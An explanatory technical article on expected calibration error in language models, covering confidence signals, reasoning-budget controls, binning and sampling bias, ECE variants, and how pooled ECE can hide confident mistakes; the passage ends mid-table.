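# Expected calibration error in reasoning models: how it changes with reasoning budget and how it can hide confident mistakes

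## Confidence, calibration and reasoning budgets

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises how far a model's confidence in its answers differs from how often those answers are right. Researchers use it to judge how far to trust a large language model's confidence. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to reason at length about trick questions. Its answers were right about 74% of the time, but its average confidence was about 98%. A user who trusted that confidence would expect about 2 wrong answers in 100 and get about 26.

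### Confidence and calibration

Confidence here means the probability that a model or method assigns to an answer being correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Checking this requires many answers, because even a well-calibrated model will get some of its 0.8-confidence answers wrong. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and assigns 0.6 to each is perfectly calibrated, while a model that gets 90% right and assigns 1 to each is overconfident.

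Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compute the overconfidence gap alongside ECE because ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The gap, a simpler measure from psychology, is mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers. It is positive when a model is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident. In the Llama case it is 0.984 − 0.739 = 0.245, or about 25 percentage points.

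The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can be small even when a model is poorly calibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and gets 70% right in each half. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the gap is zero, although its confidence is off by 0.2 in each half.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

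A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. This process doesn't directly produce a probability that the finished answer is true, so researchers have to estimate it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the estimation methods by the model access and computation they require.

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Verbalized confidence is the confidence that a model states in words or as a number, and anyone with access to the model's text output can obtain it. Hiremath and Hiremath followed each answer with a request for a number from 0 to 1. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models choose among ten bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In a variant known as P(True), researchers show the model its own answer in a second query and ask how likely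 that answer is to be correct. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, include an indirect version in which the model may answer or pass, and scores +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The expected score for answering is positive only if the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, so a model that passes is acting as if its confidence were lower than that.

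The main objection to using a model's stated confidence is that the number is itself generated text. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that it may reflect patterns in the training data, the wording of the request or the fluency of the reasoning just before it, and that it need not match any probability inside the model. This is a problem for a study of long reasoning, where the model writes a lot of fluent text before giving the number. They defend using the number because users and downstream systems see it, so its errors matter whatever causes them.

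Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its output probabilities. Before picking each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the answer's tokens. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.432 and the geometric mean is its cube root, about 0.76. A plain product would shrink with every extra token, giving long answers low confidence scores merely because of their length.

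Token probability measures how likely a string of words is after a given text, so it reflects truth only indirectly. If a model splits its probability between two spellings of the right name, each spelling will have a low probability. Kim and Kang also stress that the same answer gets a different score after a bare question than after the prompt that produced it. In a reasoning model, the preceding text includes the reasoning. If the last line of the reasoning already states an answer, the tokens that repeat it will tend to score close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

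The remaining common method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, draw K additional answers and use the share that match the original:

agreement = (number of additional answers that match) / K

With K = 3, the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the method requires K extra runs per question. It also needs a rule for what counts as a match. Researchers usually compare samples by meaning, so that "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" count as the same answer. The method can't detect a mistake that all the samples share. They all come from the same model, so if it has learned something false, it may repeat the falsehood every time, and the method then assigns the highest confidence to a wrong answer.

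These methods can disagree about a single answer even when each works as intended. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and states a confidence of 0.95. The token "Sydney" had a probability of only 0.55, with most of the rest on "Canberra", and three further runs give Canberra twice and Sydney once, an agreement of 0.33. The stated confidence depends on what the model has learned to write after such an answer, the token probability measures how likely the word was at that point in the text, and the agreement measures how often the model repeats the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes the same pattern in real models, with high stated confidence alongside widely spread token probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues argue on such grounds that researchers should stop treating the signals as interchangeable. An ECE figure is therefore hard to interpret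 without knowing which signal was used to calculate it.

### Comparing confidence with outcomes

A reliability diagram compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, whichever signal the confidence comes from. The researcher marks each answer right or wrong and sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Each bin is plotted as one point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

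- Of 50 answers with confidence near 0.95, 35 are right. The point sits at (0.95, 0.70), well below the diagonal.
- Of 20 answers with confidence near 0.65, 13 are right. The point sits at (0.65, 0.65), on the diagonal.

The points do not show how many answers each bin holds, and a model may put nearly all of its answers into the top one or two bins, so Yoon and colleagues print a chart of bin sizes beside the diagram. ECE summarizes the diagram as the points' average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by each bin's share of the answers.

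A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint about which answers to check. The ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones is called discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

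- Two right answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong answers have 0.8 and 0.4, which makes four right–wrong pairs.
- The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

Only the order counts here. Halving all four confidences would leave AUROC at 0.75 while turning an overconfident model into an underconfident one.

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with the outcome scored 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. For the same four answers:

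- The squared differences are 0.01 and 0.09 for the right answers, 0.64 and 0.16 for the wrong ones.
- Their sum is 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.90 / 4 = 0.225.

The wrong answer at confidence 0.8 contributes 0.64 of that 0.90. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but the score is still an average, so a few of them can go unnoticed among many good answers.

Ghosh and colleagues use an old result from weather forecasting to take the score apart:

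Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the mean squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy, and it is higher when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), so it depends only on the share of answers that are right.

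For example, two methods assign confidence to the same 100 answers, 50 of which are right. The first assigns 0.5 to every answer, so its reliability and resolution are both 0 and its Brier score is 0.25. The second assigns 0.9 to 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 0.1 to the other 50, 5 of them right. Its reliability is also 0, but its resolution is 0.16 and its Brier score is 0.09. Both methods have an ECE of 0, but AUROC is 0.5 for the uninformative first method and 0.9 for the second.

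### What a reasoning budget is and how to set one

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI calls the tokens in these steps reasoning tokens, and according to its developer guide, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. A reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning a model is allowed or told to do before it answers. The controls for setting this budget differ considerably in how far they let the model deviate from it.

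An instruction in the prompt is the loosest way to set a reasoning budget. Hiremath and Hiremath define the budget as an upper limit on reasoning tokens, with levels of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048, but they set it by wording alone. At the lowest level, they told the model to answer directly. At the second, they asked for two or three sentences of reasoning, and at the third, for a structured, step-by-step solution. At the highest, they told the model to work through the problem completely, try several approaches and check its work. These instructions change the kind of reasoning as well as its length, since only the highest level includes checking.

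A prompt can also state a numerical limit on reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, distinguish prompts that state a maximum number of tokens, prompts that state a maximum number of steps of about 100 tokens each, and generic prompts to think for a short or a long time. The model may ignore any of these requests. For example, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested prompts that told DeepSeek-R1 to finish within 100 tokens of a stated budget, and the model did not comply.

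A token cap is a hard limit that the software enforces. OpenAI lets developers cap the total number of tokens in a response, including both reasoning and visible text. If reasoning uses up the cap, the response stops and may contain no visible answer, which leaves nothing to grade and no confidence to compare with the result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts a "thinking budget" of 0 to 24,576 tokens, but this is a guide rather than a cap, and the model can use more or fewer tokens.

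Developers of commercial models now favour named effort levels over numeric token budgets. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation lists five levels, from low to max, and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At any level, the model still thinks longer about hard problems than easy ones, and at low effort some models may skip thinking on simple problems. The setting also affects the visible reply and any tool use. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to Claude models on Amazon's cloud, several recent Claude models do not accept a fixed number of thinking tokens. Outside researchers studying these models can choose an effort level and then count the tokens used, but they cannot fix the count in advance.

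With an open-weight model, researchers can edit the text while the model is generating it. If they insert the marker that normally ends the reasoning, the model immediately gives its current best answer. Muennighoff and colleagues named this kind of intervention budget forcing. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) applies it at limits from 64 to 2,048 tokens and adds the stop phrase that Qwen3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, uses for this purpose. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), the model writes one chain of reasoning per question without being told its budget, and the budgets differ only in where the researchers cut that chain. Yoon and colleagues use the same method to end the reasoning at many points and record the answer and confidence at each.

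Budget forcing can also lengthen reasoning. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the program suppresses the end marker and appends a word such as "Wait", and the model continues, often by rechecking what it has written. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses two versions. One appends "Wait" a chosen number of times and lets the length vary, up to the model's maximum of about 32,000 tokens. The other keeps appending it until the reasoning reaches an exact token count, then lets the model answer. The second version gives the tightest control over length, but Muennighoff and colleagues warn that pushing the model past its stopping point too often can lead to repetitive loops instead of further reasoning.

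### The two questions

A single expected calibration error (ECE) figure doesn't show how a reasoning model's miscalibration is spread across questions. The same ECE could come from slight overconfidence on every question or from a handful of questions that the model repeatedly gets wrong with near-certainty. Those wrong answers are confident errors, meaning wrong answers with confidence above a stated threshold, such as 0.9. Someone deciding which answers to check would want to know which case applies, because they can look for a small, identifiable set of bad questions.

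Longer reasoning often produces more correct answers, but it doesn't necessarily lower ECE, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Reasoning can raise the two at different rates. If accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while mean confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the model is right more often but also more overconfident. Hiremath and Hiremath claim that ECE is non-monotone, meaning that it changes direction at least once as the reasoning budget increases. However, their published ECE values are incompatible with the definition of ECE they use, so the claim needs other evidence.

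## How expected calibration error is computed

Written as a formula, expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average distance of a reliability diagram's points from the diagonal, is:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, conf_b is their mean confidence and acc_b is the share that are right. The vertical bars remove the sign, so overconfidence and underconfidence both add to the total. ECE ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

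### Where the formula comes from

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) to evaluate methods that correct a classifier's probabilities after training. They used it again in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which later work usually cites. Their classifiers predicted yes-or-no outcomes. They sorted the predictions into ten bins and, in each bin, compared the predicted probability of a yes with how often a yes occurred.

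Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied the formula to networks that choose among many classes. They kept only the network's highest-ranked class, treated its probability as the confidence, and recorded whether the choice was correct. This can put a prediction in a different bin than the 2014 version would. If a classifier gives a patient a 0.1 probability of cancer, the 2014 version puts that prediction in a bin near 0.1, while the 2017 version treats it as the answer "no cancer" with confidence 0.9. The 2017 version suits language models because it needs only an answer, a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer is correct.

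Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width that include their upper edge and exclude their lower one. With ten bins, the top bin holds confidences above 0.9 and up to 1. This rarely matters for an image classifier, whose probabilities almost never fall exactly on an edge, but it can matter for a language model that states its confidence as a round number. A stated 0.9 goes into the same bin as 0.85, but a program that includes the lower edge instead would put it with 0.95. A stated confidence of exactly 0 falls in no bin unless the programmer makes an exception for it.

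*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) reports that 15 equal-width bins have become the most common choice. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2017 formula with 15 bins.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives only three levels of confidence, each of which falls in its own bin.

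| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence − accuracy | Multiplied by share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | +0.10 | +0.040 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.015 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.015 |

ECE is the sum of the absolute values in the last column, 0.040 + 0.015 + 0.015 = 0.07. Adding the same values with their signs gives the overconfidence gap, 0.040 + 0.015 − 0.015 = 0.04. This equals the mean confidence of 0.77 minus the accuracy of 0.73 (73 of the 100 answers are right).

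The whole difference between 0.07 and 0.04 comes from the bottom bin, where the model is underconfident. That bin adds 0.015 to ECE and subtracts 0.015 from the gap, which puts the two measures 0.03 apart. The same holds for any set of answers. If U is the total contribution of the underconfident bins, with its sign removed, then

ECE = gap + 2U

Naeini and colleagues also defined maximum calibration error, the largest difference in any bin. Here it is 0.10, from the top bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But a bin with only two or three answers can determine the result.

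### Limits set by mean confidence and accuracy

Papers often report accuracy and mean confidence without the individual answers. Those two numbers still give a lower and an upper bound on ECE, whatever bins the researchers used.

The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality, which states that the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. Write w_b for the share of answers in bin b. The gap is the sum of the signed differences, so

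|gap| = |Σ w_b (conf_b − acc_b)| ≤ Σ w_b |conf_b − acc_b| = ECE

ECE is therefore at least as large as the absolute overconfidence gap. The two are equal when no bin errs in the opposite direction from the others, which is always true with a single bin. Morosini and colleagues point out that once a network gets every training example right, no bin can be overconfident, so its ECE on those examples is 1 minus mean confidence, however the bins are chosen.

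The upper limit comes from asking how large U can get. An underconfident bin has accuracy above its confidence, but accuracy can't exceed 1, so the bin can miss by no more than 1 − conf_b. Adding up w_b (1 − conf_b) over the underconfident bins gives at most what the same sum gives over all bins, which is 1 minus mean confidence. For a model that is overconfident on average, this means

gap ≤ ECE ≤ gap + 2 × (1 − mean confidence)

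In the 100-answer example, the possible range of ECE is wide, from 0.04 to 0.50, because mean confidence is only 0.77. The range narrows quickly as a model becomes more confident. With mean confidence 0.97 and accuracy 0.80, ECE must lie between 0.17 and 0.23.

One set of answers can reach both ends of that range. An example is a set with 80 answers at confidence 1, of which 60 are right, and 20 at confidence 0.85, all right.

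- Ten equal-width bins separate the two groups. The first is overconfident by 0.25 and the second underconfident by 0.15, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.23.
- Five equal-width bins put both groups in the top bin, which runs from 0.8 to 1. The underconfident answers now offset some of the overconfident ones, and ECE is 0.17.

Both limits also hold for averages over repeated runs, so they apply even when a paper reports only mean values. A published ECE that falls outside the range by more than rounding is either wrong or computed with a different formula. The limits are therefore useful for checking figures such as those of Hiremath and Hiremath.

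### Binning lowers the error

The ECE in a paper is an estimate from a limited number of answers. The quantity behind it is the population ECE, which is the value the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions, with accuracy known separately at every exact level of confidence:

population ECE = E[ |P(correct | confidence = p) − p| ]

The E stands for an average over all the confidences p that the model gives. This average is simple to calculate when a model uses only a few confidence levels, such as ten verbal bands. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* calls checking calibration straightforward in that case, because each level can have its own point on the diagram. Token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so hardly any two answers share one. A researcher then has to group unequal confidences to have anything to average, and the grouping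 discards information.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that binning can lower the population value but never raise it. This again follows from the triangle inequality, applied here within each bin. If accuracy is above confidence in one part of a bin and below it in another, the errors cancel before the formula takes the absolute value.

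In their example of how much miscalibration the calculation can miss, a predictor's confidence rises slightly across a range of cases, say from 0.48 to 0.52. The predicted event always happens in the middle half of the range and never in the outer quarters.

- Each case has its own confidence value, so the exact confidence determines whether the event happens. A prediction of about 0.5 is then always off by about 0.5, and the population ECE is 0.5.
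- Two bins, split at 0.5, each contain the event half of the time. Their mean confidences are 0.49 and 0.51, so the binned ECE is 0.01.

In general, the binned value is ε/4, where ε is the width of the range of confidences. Narrowing the range can therefore bring the binned value arbitrarily close to zero while the population value stays at 0.5.

This example is artificial, but Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, found a milder form of the problem in practice. They took an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy, recalibrated its probabilities with a standard method, and measured its calibration on 25,000 held-out images. With 15 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins revealed an error at least twice as large. Their main measure was the root-mean-square difference, which gives large errors more weight than ECE does, but they report the same pattern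 for ECE.

Using more bins can't fully solve this problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when confidence varies continuously, no method can certify from a finite sample that the population ECE is small unless it assumes something about how accuracy changes with confidence. Without such an assumption, any valid upper bound on the ECE will usually be at least the average distance between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 0.9, that distance is about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, however large the sample.

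### Small samples raise the estimate

Sampling noise has the opposite effect. A calibrated model that gives 20 answers with confidence 0.9 should get 18 right on average, but it might get 16 or 20 in a particular sample. ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence, so both results count as error. The overconfidence gap is signed, so its positive and negative chance errors average out to zero across samples.

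For a bin of n answers from a model that is calibrated at confidence p, accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the variation is roughly normal, its average size with the sign removed is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

expected error in a calibrated bin ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This is a special case of a formula that Gruber and Buettner (2022) derive in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* for bins with any amount of true error. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might answer 45 questions.

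- If all 45 answers have confidence 0.95 and share one bin, the expected ECE is 0.8 × √(0.0475/45), or about 0.03.
- If they fall into five bins of nine answers, each with confidence near 0.75, the expected ECE is 0.8 × √(0.1875/9), or about 0.115. Spreading the five bins from 0.55 to 0.95 instead gives 0.105.

The normal approximation is good enough even for nine answers, where an exact binomial calculation gives 0.117. The noise is about four times as large in the second case because spreading the answers over five bins leaves fewer in each, and because outcomes vary more at a confidence of 0.75 than at 0.95. Each of these roughly doubles the noise. A bin of nine answers at exactly 0.75 can never have an error of zero, because the model would have to get 6.75 of them right. ECE can therefore change by several hundredths when the spread of a model's confidences changes, even if its calibration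 stays perfect, which matters for any comparison between two reasoning budgets.

In the 100-answer example, a perfectly calibrated model that gave the same confidences would have an expected ECE of about 0.05, so the observed 0.07 is weak evidence of miscalibration. The top bin alone is stronger evidence, since a calibrated model would get 34 or fewer of its 40 answers right only about 1.4% of the time. The overall ECE obscures this evidence because most of the expected noise comes from the two lower bins.

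The upward bias is largest for well-calibrated models. When a bin's true error is several times its sampling noise, the difference between measured accuracy and confidence almost never changes sign, so taking its absolute value has almost no effect. For example, if 45 answers have confidence 0.95 and the model's true accuracy is 0.75, Gruber and Buettner's formula gives an expected error of 0.2000, practically the true 0.20. The bias therefore tends to make well-calibrated models look worse, which shrinks the apparent difference between them and poorly calibrated ones.

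Roelofs and colleagues used simulations to find how many answers a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs to detect miscalibration. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. The simulated confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Estimates would be less noisy for a model whose confidences stay close to 1, but many experiments on language models use only a few hundred questions or fewer.

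Guarantees without assumptions are even weaker. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true binned ECE is at most the estimate plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of answers and δ is the accepted chance that this bound is wrong. With δ = 0.05 and 100 answers, the margin is about 0.245, so the estimate of 0.07 guarantees only a true binned ECE below about 0.32. With 10,000 answers, the margin falls to about 0.024.

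Binning lowers the reported ECE and noise raises it, so the reported value can be above or below the population value. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size. If ECE rises when a researcher uses more bins on a small dataset, the extra bins may have uncovered hidden error or only added noise, and the researcher can't tell which from ECE alone.

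### Variants of ECE

**Equal-mass bins** each hold the same number of answers. When confidences cluster, equal-width bins work badly because one bin holds nearly all the answers and the rest are almost empty. Equal-mass bins divide the range where confidences cluster more finely and leave no bin with only two or three answers. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins on all three image datasets they simulated. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) uses 15 equal-mass bins for this reason.

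Equal-mass bins still allow errors to cancel within a bin, and noise still pushes the estimate up. They can also split answers with the same confidence arbitrarily. In the 100-answer example, ten bins of ten would divide the 40 answers at 0.95 into four groups. Those groups contribute 0.04 to ECE if the six wrong answers are spread as evenly as possible, and 0.07 if all six land in the same group. Unless the program keeps tied answers together, the result depends on the order of the data file.

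**Debiased estimators** subtract the error that noise alone would produce. This is easiest for squared differences. Sampling noise inflates a bin's squared difference by the variance of the bin's accuracy, which can be estimated as acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1). For the top bin of the example, the squared difference is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.85 × 0.15/39 = 0.0033, which leaves 0.0067. In the other two bins the correction is larger than the squared difference, and the weighted total is about −0.0005. The true squared error cannot be negative, but a negative estimate indicates that the three bins together show no more error than noise would explain.

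Kumar and colleagues took this kind of estimator from weather forecasting and proved that it needs fewer answers than the ordinary one. The number it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins itself. The subtraction corrects only for the size of the sample, so error that cancels within a bin stays hidden.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a sweep estimator as another way to reduce bias. It starts with few equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. In their simulations of realistic image classifiers, its average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, although the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models. The sweep method assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues argue that this should hold for classifiers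 trained in the usual way, but their argument doesn't cover confidence that a language model states as a number when asked. If a model were most confident on questions it tends to get wrong, accuracy could fall between bins with only two of them. The method would then use a single bin and return the absolute overconfidence gap, which is the lowest value ECE can have.

**Smooth calibration error** does away with bins. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, define it as the largest value that the following average can take:

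average of h(confidence) × (outcome − confidence)

The outcome is again 1 or 0. The function h assigns each confidence level a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two levels can differ by no more than the levels themselves, so levels 0.2 apart have weights at most 0.2 apart. Population ECE is the same maximum with no limit on how fast h can change, and binned ECE is the maximum when h must be constant within each bin. If h must be constant everywhere, the maximum is the absolute overconfidence gap.

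For the 100-answer example, ECE uses weights of −1 at confidences 0.95 and 0.75, where the model is overconfident, and +1 at 0.55, where it is underconfident. A smooth function can't change from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.2. The largest total it can give comes from weights of −1, −1 and −0.8, which yield 0.040 + 0.015 − 0.012 = 0.043. This is only slightly more than the gap of 0.04 and well below the ECE of 0.07.

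Population ECE can change abruptly when confidences barely move, a serious defect that the smooth error avoids. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a predictor that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Letting its confidence vary between 0.48 and 0.52 raises the population ECE to 0.5, while the smooth error stays at or below 0.01. The smooth error is also easier to estimate. It requires no choice of bins, and Futami and Nitanda cite a result that the difference between its sample and population values shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

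The drawback is that overconfidence at one confidence level and underconfidence at a nearby level largely cancel, as in the 100-answer example. A reliability diagram is more useful for checking whether a model is overconfident at 0.95 in particular.

*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports another bin-free check alongside ECE, because ECE depends on the binning. The check fits a logistic curve that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the stated probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and a slope below 1 indicates probabilities that are too extreme. The slope and intercept summarize the direction of the error, which ECE omits, but the fit assumes that the miscalibration follows a particular shape. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so a researcher would first have to replace such values with slightly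 lower ones. Like ECE and its variants, the curve uses only confidences and outcomes, so it can't distinguish between questions that received the same confidence.

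## How a low average error can hide confident mistakes

Two models can have the same expected calibration error (ECE) even if one makes many of its mistakes on a fixed set of questions and the other is liable to make them on any question. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, with a confidence of 0.85 in every answer.

- Model A has an 80% chance of getting each question right.
- Model B has an 88.9% chance of getting each of 900 questions right, and it always gets the other 100 wrong.

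Each model gets about 800 of 1,000 answers right, since 88.9% of 900 is about 800. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.80, so both models have an ECE of 0.05. Plotting confidence against outcome for a single run doesn't distinguish the models either, because both plots have about 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones at the same confidence.

A user could remove most of Model A's mistakes by asking each question several times and taking the most common answer, because the mistakes fall on different questions in each run. With Model B, about half of the wrong answers in any run come from the same 100 questions, and asking those again never helps. If a user could identify and exclude those questions, the remaining answers would be slightly more reliable than the stated 0.85.

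If both models lower their confidence to 0.80, both have an ECE of 0. Model A's confidence is then correct for every question. Model B's confidence is too low by 0.089 on 900 questions and too high by 0.80 on the other 100, but these errors cancel in the average.

### What the usual scores leave out

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this problem in classifiers. In their example, a calibrated classifier gives each person in a group a 0.6 probability of having cancer, and 60% of them do. Yet it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

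They split the Brier score in a way that isolates the problem:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the same quantity as reliability. Grouping loss is the variance of p among questions with the same confidence, where p is the true probability that the language model gets a particular question right. Irreducible loss is the average of p(1 − p), which would remain even if the model's confidence equaled p on every question.

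| At confidence 0.85 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.1625 | 0.1625 |
| Calibration loss | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Grouping loss | 0 | 0.0711 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.1600 | 0.0889 |

AUROC and the Brier score are no better than ECE at separating the two models, because all three use only confidences and outcomes. The last two rows do separate them, but computing those rows requires p for each question. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that estimating individual probabilities is impossible in general, so they work with subgroups. With a language model, a researcher can instead estimate p by asking the same question many times.

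### Over- and underconfidence cancel

Model B is an extreme case of cancellation, but cancellation also happens across ordinary school subjects. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) measured a model's ECE on five combined subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The combined ECE was 0.02, lower than on any of the five subjects separately, because the model was overconfident in some and underconfident in others. Virology had the highest ECE, at about 0.07. LLaMA-65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, also had a lower ECE on the whole exam than on most of its subjects.

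Part of this is arithmetic, because the pooled ECE can never exceed the weighted average of the subjects' ECEs if the bins stay the same. Having few questions per subject also adds noise, which pushes the subjects' ECEs up. However, Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a dataset with larger samples, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Cancellation also affects confidence estimated from repeated sampling. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were across samples. Across all 5,000 people, the reliability curve was close to the diagonal. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost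 all Indian and Chinese people.

The estimated grouping loss on these questions is only about 2% of the Brier score, but this is a lower bound. It is also an average over all the people in the sample, so a small group with badly wrong confidence has little effect on it, as with ECE.

A pooled ECE can mislead even when errors barely cancel out. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested whether language models correctly flagged harmful content in about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Hu used the probability of the model's chosen option as its confidence. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on the harmful items and 0.730 on the benign ones, about 85% of which it wrongly flagged. Its pooled ECE was 0.368, close to the average of the two figures (0.38). The pooled figure far overstates the model's calibration error on harmful items and far understates it on benign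 ones.

In the same study, OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the lowest pooled ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, at 0.127. Anyone choosing a moderator by pooled ECE would have picked it, but it missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any of the other four. Its ECE was 0.039 on one benchmark, Aegis, and 0.446 on another, BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items. Each benchmark has about 200 items, so sampling noise could account for a few hundredths of the difference in ECE but not most of it.

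### Stating the average accuracy gives an ECE of zero

ECE is also 0 for a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) uses this case to argue that a model can have an ECE of 0 even when its confidence carries no information.

Recalibration can have nearly the same effect without any model doing this deliberately. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) asked several models 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. Llama-3.3-70B stated an average confidence of 0.985 and got 69% right. Voss then applied Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to one set of answers and uses it to adjust the confidences of another. ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.029 on 1,000 test questions.

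AUROC stayed at 0.518, because a curve that always rises keeps the confidences in the same order. The Brier score improved from 0.313 to 0.216, but replacing every confidence with 0.69 would give about 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214. The recalibrated confidence was therefore no more useful than a single number for the whole dataset, although its ECE was excellent.

Ghosh and colleagues found a less extreme version of this when they compared three confidence signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The signals were verbalized confidence, which the models expressed by choosing one of five labels; a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations; and the agreement among ten sampled answers.

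| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
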